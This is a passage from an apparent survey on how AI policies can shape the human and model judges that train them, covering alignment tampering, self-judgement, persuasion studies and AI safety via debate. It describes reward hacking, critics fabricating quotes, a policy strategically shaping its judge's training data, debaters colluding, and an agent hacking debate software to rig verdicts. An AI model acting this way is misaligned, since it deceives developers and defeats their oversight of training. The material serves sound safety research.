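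These precautions make the verdicts cleaner, but they don't determine what quality people are judging. Meta's annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. In week-long trials, seven of the eight models released to the public increased engagement, in the best case by 19.4 per cent on a measure of its depth. Users may want an entertainment app to be more engaging, but a model that successfully manipulated their attention would also increase engagement, so the two can't be distinguished from these figures.

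### Persuading a judge and changing one

All the human evidence so far is about people's immediate reactions to an output. Judge shifting is slower, and an experiment from November 2026 gives an idea of how hard it may be.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

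| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

If the same figures applied to verdicts, persuasion would be the much stronger incentive. If a judge would otherwise rate two answers equally and influence gives one of them a lead of 1 point, the Nash method with the penalty τ at 0.1 multiplies that answer's odds by about 1.1. A lead of 21 points multiplies them by about 8.

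There are several reasons not to apply the figures so directly. The participants reported their views on a policy rather than judging the chatbot's answers. The covert chatbot could argue only once the policy came up, whereas the openly persuasive conversation was entirely about the policy, so the gap may reflect the amount of argument as much as its openness. The chatbot also argued against what people already believed, and it may be easier to strengthen a homeowner's existing preference for confident advice, or to create one on a question they have never considered. Finally, the researchers instructed their chatbot to persuade rather than training it over many rounds on whatever worked.

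Velez and colleagues find their result reassuring for democracy because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. But evaluators have to read what the model writes, including its best arguments for its own answer, and they can't change the subject. The effect also only has to last until they submit their verdict.

The arguments AI systems make are getting stronger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world championship debaters in experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts had chosen their topics and researched them in advance. The advantage seemed to come from producing large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. An evaluator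 with a few minutes per answer would struggle to check so many claims, so limiting the length of answers might help, though it would also exclude some useful detail.

People may even rate misleading conversations more highly. In experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially. Participants rated the version that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative, so training on those ratings would have reinforced the wrong one. Each participant talked with only one version, so a direct comparison might have given a different result.

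Costello and colleagues also found that later corrections reversed the effect on people's beliefs, and that instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. For training on human verdicts, the first finding supports asking evaluators to judge a sample of answers again after they have seen a correction. The instruction is harder to use, because a model trained to win favorable verdicts may learn to ignore it.

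None of these studies followed evaluators who judge one model's answers for weeks, the situation where judge shifting would matter most. A direct test could give two groups of evaluators the same fixed set of answers to compare at the beginning and end of two months. In between, one group would work with a model trained on its verdicts and the other with a model that never changed. If only the first group's choices on the fixed set moved towards its model's habits, the training would have changed the judges.

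## How a model can shape the comparisons its judge learns from

A judge model is easier to change than a person because developers retrain it on purpose. If they retrain it on comparisons of the policy's recent answers, the new judge can learn to prefer answers with the policy's bad habits, even if every verdict is sincere and recorded accurately.

Suppose the household assistant's careful drafts happen to recommend one brand of boiler, while its careless drafts mention no brand. The homeowner doesn't care about brands and picks the careful drafts. The log records which drafts the homeowner picked but not why, so a model fitted to it can predict those choices from the careful reasoning, the brand name or both. If the model relies even partly on the brand name, training the assistant against it will favour that brand.

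Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee named and tested this effect in *Alignment Tampering* (2026). It is a form of judge shifting when the judge learns from the skewed comparisons. Despite its name, it isn't signal tampering, because nobody alters a verdict.

### A policy whose good answers mention AI

Hahm and colleagues deliberately paired a harmless habit, frequent use of the word "AI", with good answers. They had GPT-4.1-mini write two kinds of answer to prompts containing the phrase "can you". The good answers were accurate and safe, and used "AI" in almost every sentence. The bad ones told the user to do something harmful, gave no warning and didn't use the word. Hahm and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, to produce both kinds. The fine-tuned model used "AI" in 42.4 per cent of its answers to "can you" prompts and in 11.8 per cent of its other answers.

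Next they sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked the four for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a training pair. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4 per cent of the time. But a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on its rankings gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 76.9 per cent of such pairs.

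| Method | Share of answers with the keyword, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, using the reward model | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| DPO, directly on the pairs | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Best of 16 answers, chosen by the reward model | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The last method only selects among answers and doesn't train the policy. Under all three methods, the win rate against the starting policy rose along with the keyword's share.

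To check that the pattern wasn't specific to GPT-4.1, Hahm and colleagues asked 20 people to pick the best and worst of four answers to 50 prompts each. They built two more policies, one whose keyword answers were only slightly better than its other answers and one whose keyword answers were about as good as the rest.

| Judge and policy | Only the best answer has the keyword | Only the worst has it | Share of these pairs that the keyword answer wins |
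|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, large quality gap | 41.21% | 0.12% | 99.7% |
| People, large quality gap | 36.05% | 1.31% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4.1, slight gap | 22.56% | 0.66% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4.1, negligible gap | 5.74% | 9.21% | 38.4% |

With a negligible gap, choosing the best of several answers did not make the keyword more common. With a slight gap, choosing the best of 16 raised the keyword's share from 11.0 to 33.2 per cent. The slight gap may have had so much effect partly because the pairs contained only the best and worst of each set of four answers, which makes small differences in quality look decisive.

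Best-of-16 selection also amplified nine less benign behaviours. Three were propaganda for sexism, populism and militarism, and three were promotion of Tesla, Nike and Coca-Cola. The other three were talk of self-preservation, requests for more information or resources, and attempts to improve the model's own reasoning. The effect did not depend on the trigger phrase either. When good answers used "AI" on every kind of prompt, the keyword's share rose from 45.4 to 97.2 per cent.

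### How much of the effect comes from the judge

Hahm and colleagues repeated the selection with four outside reward models that had never learned from the policy's answers. All four preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar, yet the keyword still became more common. The judges were right to prefer a safe answer that mentions AI too often over a dangerous one that doesn't, and the policy offered few answers that were both safe and free of the keyword. So part of the main result can occur without any change in the judge.

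Hahm and colleagues also tested the effect of the skewed comparisons alone. They took two models with no link between the keyword and quality, and trained them with PPO against reward models fitted to those comparisons. At the checkpoints with the highest win rates, the keyword's share had risen from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in one model and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in the other. The skewed comparisons can therefore pass on the habit by themselves, but much more weakly than the rise to 100 per cent suggests. Even a small share of them may matter, since amplification appeared in a separate best-of-N test when they made up 5 per cent of the preference data.

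The researchers built in the correlation between the keyword and quality. Once the keyword predicted winning, the updates favoured it, but nothing in the experiment rewarded the policy for creating the correlation. A policy that understood its training and aimed to preserve a habit could save its best work for answers that displayed the habit. The study shows that this strategy could work, but not that any model has used it. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether alignment tampering arises in ordinary training.

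### Habits that nobody planned

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar process that began by accident. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins or gremlins in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked. That personality accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin".

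According to OpenAI, training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happened to contain the creatures. The habit spread to answers without the Nerdy instruction, and the company then found many goblins in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. This is good evidence that training can reinforce an irrelevant habit along with a rewarded quality, and that the habit can re-enter training through a model's own outputs. But the loop OpenAI documented ran mainly through examples for the policy to imitate. OpenAI mentioned preference data only as another possible route and did not show that the goblins had changed a judge.

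People's verdicts may have spread other verbal habits. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared Meta's Llama 3.2-3B before and after instruction and preference training. When continuing scientific abstracts, the model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words before this training and 51.4 times after. Juzek and Ward then showed people pairs of abstracts matched for length and content, one with many of the words that the trained model overused and one with few. People chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4 per cent of the time, a preference too slight for any one evaluator to notice. They may have liked the words themselves or some other quality that came with them, and we can't tell which from their choices.

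### What the remedies cost

Hahm and colleagues retrained the judge on the policy's latest answers for five rounds, restarting the policy from its original state each time. By the fifth round, the keyword spread much more slowly, but the answers also improved more slowly. Both answers used the keyword in 64.52 per cent of the pairs by then, so the judge could learn nothing about the keyword from those pairs. When only one answer used it, that answer still won almost every time, so retraining had made misleading pairs a smaller share of the data but added no evidence against the keyword.

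Three reward models designed to resist reward hacking did no better. With PPO, WARM's win rate rose above 90 per cent, but the keyword appeared in every answer. InfoRM and RRM limited the keyword to 59 and 67 per cent of answers, but their win rates reached only 64 and 70 per cent.

Some of this loss of quality probably comes from the experiment's design. Hahm and colleagues had taught the policy to write good answers with the keyword and bad ones without it, so discouraging the keyword also discouraged most of the good answers. Quality might fall less in an ordinary model that can already write well without the bad habit being discouraged.

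They also tried to detect the problem by checking whether a policy's answers to a prompt fall into two clusters with different rewards. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", the actual trigger, but only 44 per cent of those prompts were true positives.

Scoring answers out of ten wouldn't solve the problem, because a score leaves out the judge's reasons just as a comparison does. Comparisons do have one advantage, since a developer can construct two answers that differ in a single feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) corrects preference models that overvalue features like length and jargon by adding such pairs to the training data, with the answer that has the unwanted feature marked as the loser. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, instead adjust a finished reward model, and report that this reduces simple biases without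 making its scores worse. Both methods require the developer to suspect a particular bias first, and a bias toward goblins is harder to suspect than one toward length.

### Judges without a hidden score

DPO still assumes a hidden score. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, that score was higher with the keyword in 74.4 per cent of matched pairs, close to the reward model's 76.9 per cent. These figures don't show whether a method that assumes no score would avoid this.

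There is little reason to expect methods that allow for cyclic preferences to prevent this, because they usually still fit a preference model to the recorded verdicts, as Zeng and colleagues note. If answers with the keyword win 99.7 per cent of the informative pairs, a preference model can learn to favour the keyword even if it can represent cycles.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Bradley–Terry models and general preference models, which don't assume a single score, on the same public dataset. They then used each to train a policy with two existing methods, SPPO and GPO. They measured how often a model judge preferred the policies' answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, correcting for length.

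| Method and size of the judge | Extra length with the general model | Adjusted win rate, Bradley–Terry | Adjusted win rate, general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 17% | 40.01% | 36.06% |
| SPPO, 8B | 22% | 42.55% | 39.45% |
| GPO, 2B | 20% | 42.21% | 37.74% |
| GPO, 8B | 65% | 40.37% | 38.98% |

Dropping the hidden score made the answers longer and, after the correction, worse. This shows that a judge without a hidden score can pass on an unwanted preference, but it doesn't show that a policy can give the judge such a preference, because the comparisons came from a fixed dataset rather than from the policy.

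Umer and colleagues propose a method that kept answers short and raised the adjusted win rate to 56.51 per cent. Their preference model compares answers along three learned dimensions, and the method rescales each so that none can dominate. They prove that the method resists an answer that gains on one dimension but loses enough on the others. But Hahm and colleagues' keyword answers were also more accurate and safer, so they might not lose on any dimension. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling will amplify any biases in the preference model.

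### Judges queried live

If a developer asks a fixed judge about each new pair, the policy's answers can't change the judge. In the keyword experiment, if the policy occasionally wrote a good answer without "AI", GPT-4.1 would probably prefer it to a similar answer with the keyword, and training would start to remove the habit. The reward model fitted to GPT-4.1's rankings would reinforce the habit instead. But Hahm and colleagues didn't train a policy on live verdicts, and the habit might still spread if good answers without the keyword were rare.

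A live judge can, however, pass its own quirks to the policy. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write lists of numbers. They told a copy of the same model that it loved a particular animal, then chose the lists that this instruction made most likely as the preferred ones. DPO on those pairs usually increased the neutral model's preference for cats or lions, but hardly increased its preference for pandas. A second round of training weakened the overall effect under DPO but strengthened it under simple imitation of the preferred lists. When the judge stated its choice in words, as an ordinary judge would, the transfer was weak and often went in the wrong direction.

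Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect with a judge that scored each new answer during GRPO. The effect was small, and they established it in 17 of 48 experimental settings. In their example, changing the judge's favourite animal from one animal to another altered the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent. The judge in these settings was the starting version of the policy. They detected no transfer with judges from a different model family.

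Both studies examine how the judge influences the policy, the reverse of alignment tampering. The two directions of influence could reinforce each other if the judge were also learning from the policy's answers, but neither study tested this.

### Models that judge their own answers

Models now commonly evaluate themselves, which removes the separation between policy and judge. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a researcher's notes on a later model, V4 also acts as its own judge on tasks that are hard to check. *Kimi K2* describes a critic that ranks the model's answers by comparing them in pairs against written criteria. In *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, a copy of the policy compares the policy's answers, and each answer's reward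 is the share of comparisons it wins plus a reward for its outcome.

If developers keep refreshing the judge from the policy, any update that changes how the model writes may also change what it prefers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) studies a simple version of self-judgement, in which training rewards a model for agreeing with the most common answer among its own samples. It proves that the model converges on whichever answer it was most likely to give at the start. A model that gives a wrong answer half the time and the right one 40 per cent of the time would end up always giving the wrong answer.

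A less mechanical form of self-judgement can also fail. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model answered questions about the quality of its own solutions, and training rewarded favourable answers. Accuracy on reasoning problems improved at first. But after much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve.

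Self-judgement can also improve during training. *StraTA* (2026) trained an agent that flagged its own problematic steps, and compared its judgements with those of GPT-5.5, a stronger outside model. Agreement rose from 72.6 to 90.1 per cent over the first 50 training steps. But the agent's self-judgements carried little weight in the reward, which depended mainly on whether it completed the task, so they could do little to distort training.

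An outside check also helped when a model had learned to approve its own wrong solutions. Supplying the true answers for 1 per cent of the prompts prevented the collapse. For household advice, the nearest substitute for true answers is a sample of verdicts from well-informed people. Those verdicts would be less reliable than the solution to a mathematics problem, so we don't know whether 1 per cent would still be enough.

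## Whether an opposing debater protects the judge

A homeowner who can't check a boiler recommendation can ask a second adviser to look for mistakes in it. Some researchers want to build this opposition into training, so that a misleading answer has to withstand criticism before it earns a reward. Policies already compete in Nash preference training, but that competition gives neither a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

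### Two kinds of competition

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes the preference game of Munos and colleagues as constant-sum, so each policy gains when the other loses. But each policy generates its answer without access to the other's. The honest boiler draft H therefore can't include a rebuttal of the invented savings in the misleading draft M. It could include a general warning about invented savings, but M could include the same warning.

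Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which two agents read a question, state their answers, then take turns making short statements and can respond to each other. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The agents choose which answers to defend, and may even choose the same one, so the rules never force either agent to lie.

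"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge comparing only those answers might pick Bali. The first agent then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. In preference training, the judge chooses between the two opening answers, before either agent has mentioned the passport. In a debate, an agent that knows about the passport has a reason to mention it, because doing so may win it the debate.

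The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test. In their first experiment, two programs made different claims about which handwritten digit an image showed, and took turns revealing pixels to a judge that couldn't see the rest. The judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels. When an honest program debated a dishonest one, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. The rules favoured the honest program, because neither program could lie about a pixel and the dishonest one had to commit to one false digit at the start. Without the commitment rule, the honest program's win rate fell to 74.4 per cent.

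A small calculation shows how much easier refuting a lie has to be. Suppose a judge reads one boiler draft at a time, and without a critic accepts M 60 per cent of the time and H 50 per cent. A critic then attacks each draft. If it overturns a share e of M's acceptances and a share f of H's, training favours H when

0.5 (1 − f) > 0.6 (1 − e).

| Acceptances of M overturned (e) | Acceptances of H overturned (f) | M accepted | H accepted |
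|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | No critic | 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 80% | 6% | 10% |

If the critic persuades the judge to reject one good draft in five, training favours H only if the critic also overturns more than a third of M's acceptances. When false objections work as well as true ones, M keeps its lead. In the last row, the critic makes the judge reject nine good drafts in ten, but training still favours H because M does even worse.

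### Debate training on mathematics problems

Kenton and colleagues tested debate with the same kind of mathematics problems and the same weaker judge as in their pairwise experiment. A solver writes a solution, a critic argues against it, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. One model learns both roles. The solver's reward is r, the share of the judge's eight verdicts that favour the solution, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. Developers would use only the solver's first answer after training, so the critic serves only to improve the training signal.

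| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training on the true answers. The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. The judge's reliability and the policy's accuracy both fell without a critic but held up much longer with one. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is useful even if the peak is only slightly higher.

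Part of the delay in hacking may come from slower training. To keep the two players stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. But slower training wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak. Tests between earlier and later versions of the players suggested that both had mostly stopped improving after about 40 per cent of the training steps, so the debate runs were not cut off before hacking could begin.

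In this set-up, showing the judge a rival solution made hacking faster, while showing it a critique made hacking slower. That fits the difference between the two games, since a rival solution contains no information about the first one's mistakes. The critic also seems to need training alongside the solver, because fixed critics did no better than no critic in preliminary runs.

Kenton and colleagues also tested debate with their weakened judge, which had to reply briefly and without private reasoning. Its verdicts were least reliable when it read only the solution, more reliable when it also read a critique, and most reliable when the solver could reply to the critique. Adding the solver's reply made the policy nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary tests, the normal judge did not benefit from the solver's reply, probably because a single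 critique already kept its verdicts reliable.

The extra round improved the verdicts, but it didn't make the players more honest. The critic facing the weakened judge made up quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The solver responded with capital letters and accusations of its own.

Instructions to be honest had little effect when the reward conflicted with them. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and warned it against misleading the judge. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution. Training also helped in some cases by overriding a harmful instruction. When the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, with or without a critic.

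### When the critic misleads the judge

A critic rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution has its own incentive to persuade the judge. In preliminary runs without word limits, the critiques grew much longer and won on almost all prompts because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. This likely happened because every solution gets zero reward when the critic always wins, so training no longer favours good solutions over bad ones.

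Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to end in judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. The critic also benefits from moving second, since it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the solver has to prepare for any attack.

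Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, and they accept that the critic may lie. The calculation above partly supports them, because dishonest criticism does little harm unless it works better against good solutions than bad ones. That could happen if, for example, a correct but unusual proof is easier to ridicule than a wrong one that looks familiar.

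Word limits also have a drawback, since some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Even an honest critic may struggle to make its case. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and rewarded the critic based on the true answers. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too resistant to changing its verdict.

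Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment that also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics against a weaker judge. In that experiment, the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. The experiment started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the experiment's designers limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a more capable model, so their model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

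These differences may matter, but the two studies agree more than their main results suggest. Kenton and colleagues' critic also misled the judge until they limited the length of its critiques. Accuracy can also rise even when the judge is badly misled, as the last row of the table of boiler drafts shows. The solver can keep learning as long as the judge rejects correct solutions less often than wrong ones, but a developer could no longer rely on the verdicts to measure the solver's progress.

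### Judges who can and cannot use a critique

A critique helps only if it contains information the judge couldn't have worked out alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles, without any training. A stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairs of models.

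In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, they were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and the share of correct answers it rejected barely changed, which is the combination debate is meant to produce. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, though, and these critics had not been trained in a way that rewarded bluffing.

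Training debaters to win can also help model judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that model judges answered reading questions more accurately after the debaters had this training. Accuracy did not improve when a single model was trained to persuade the judge without an opponent.

People may benefit from debate more than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two claims about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. A conversation with a single adviser who argued for one of the claims barely changed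 it, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

An accuracy of 57.6 per cent is still not far above guessing between two options. Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. These models started with much higher scores than the people, so their scores had less room to rise and more room to fall.

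The debate format also doesn't make people immune to rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to first impressions. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. On average, these tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The study had too few participants to show which tactics worked.

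But Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged from the debate without tricks, so no opponent ever objected to the padding or pointed out a fallacy. They also included only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one model judge. The study therefore shows that having two speakers is not enough to protect a judge. It doesn't test the protection that debate training is supposed to provide, which is a critic trained to expose such tricks.

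### Flaws that neither debater can find

Even a fair judge needs an opponent who can find the mistake. Irving and colleagues show how powerful debate could be if the debaters had unlimited computing power. Suppose one agent says how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can check only whether a single number is prime. The agent also has to give the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent points to it. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after about 20 halvings they reach a single number, which the judge checks. The judge never has to count the primes, but the opponent has to know which half is wrong at every step.

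*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case in which the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't tell which step is false. In the example, x is a huge number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both agents that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest agent claims that x is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges, and says that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but neither agent can tell which, so an opponent who has to pick one will usually pick a true claim and lose.

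This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in earlier experiments with people as well as in theory. A boiler recommendation could hide a flaw in the same way, by resting on dozens of estimates that nobody has time to check.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' reply is to let the opponent express uncertainty instead of having to find the flaw. The agent making the claim is the prover, and its opponent is the estimator:

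1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the original claim is true.
2. The prover divides the claim into smaller claims, and the estimator says how likely each combination of them is to be true.
3. The prover picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They divide that claim in turn, and continue until a person can judge what is left.

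The prover gains if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it gets the direction wrong. The gain is larger when the error is larger. Before the last round, the protocol measures errors by checking whether the estimator's probabilities for the smaller claims fit the one it gave for the larger claim. In the last round, it measures them against the person's judgement. The prover also gains at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's first estimate.

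In the example, the estimator runs the quick test and gives x almost no chance of being prime, so the prover's false answer earns almost nothing at the start. The estimator then treats each of the ten ranges as equally likely to be the only one containing a factor, which gives each a 90 per cent chance of having none. The prover can't profit from the flaw in its argument because it can't find the factor either. Whichever range it picks probably has none, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points, and by about one point after another division into ten.

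The drawback is that an estimator can also defeat some true arguments by doubting every part a little. To prevent this, an honest prover needs a stable argument. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has ρ = 10, because ten separate 1 per cent risks can add up to 10 per cent. If a conclusion rests on a majority of studies and two-thirds of them support it, ρ = 4 however many studies there are, because the conclusion fails only if at least a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong.

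Under these conditions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can always secure a minimum expected payoff, and that an estimator using moderately more computation than a dishonest prover can keep that prover's average payoff below that minimum. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. A useful training signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates, where d is the number of rounds, compared with about q^d if the opponent picked blindly among q claims in each round. With ten claims, three rounds and ρ = 4, that is roughly 64 debates instead of 1,000.

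The protocol rejects a true claim if the prover knows only an unstable argument for it, which could exclude many mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for those. The guarantee holds only on average, not for every question, and the bound on the estimator's computation grows about eightfold with each extra claim in a round. The protocol also assumes that the person's judgement in the last round is correct, so if people share a mistaken belief about that final small claim, the prover can still exploit it.

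Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to play this game on reading questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent in the smallest version, and the prover hardly changed. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way such models learn, not just the models' size. Their experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the models never learned to play properly. They acknowledge that they didn't test obfuscated arguments, so the protocol's main advantage is still untested in practice.

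### When the two sides stop competing

All these protections assume that each agent wants to beat the other. Kenton and colleagues warn that already misaligned models could work together to fool the judge, so they propose starting debate training before a model would collude. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for honesty but concluded that the agents could then agree on a consistent set of lies.

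Signal tampering could end the competition as well. Irving and colleagues imagine an agent that breaks into the debate software and makes both sides win every time. The opponent could win by reporting the attempt before it succeeds, but once both agents are sure to win, neither gains anything by telling the judge. A developer who uses debate therefore still has to prevent the agents from tampering with the record of verdicts.
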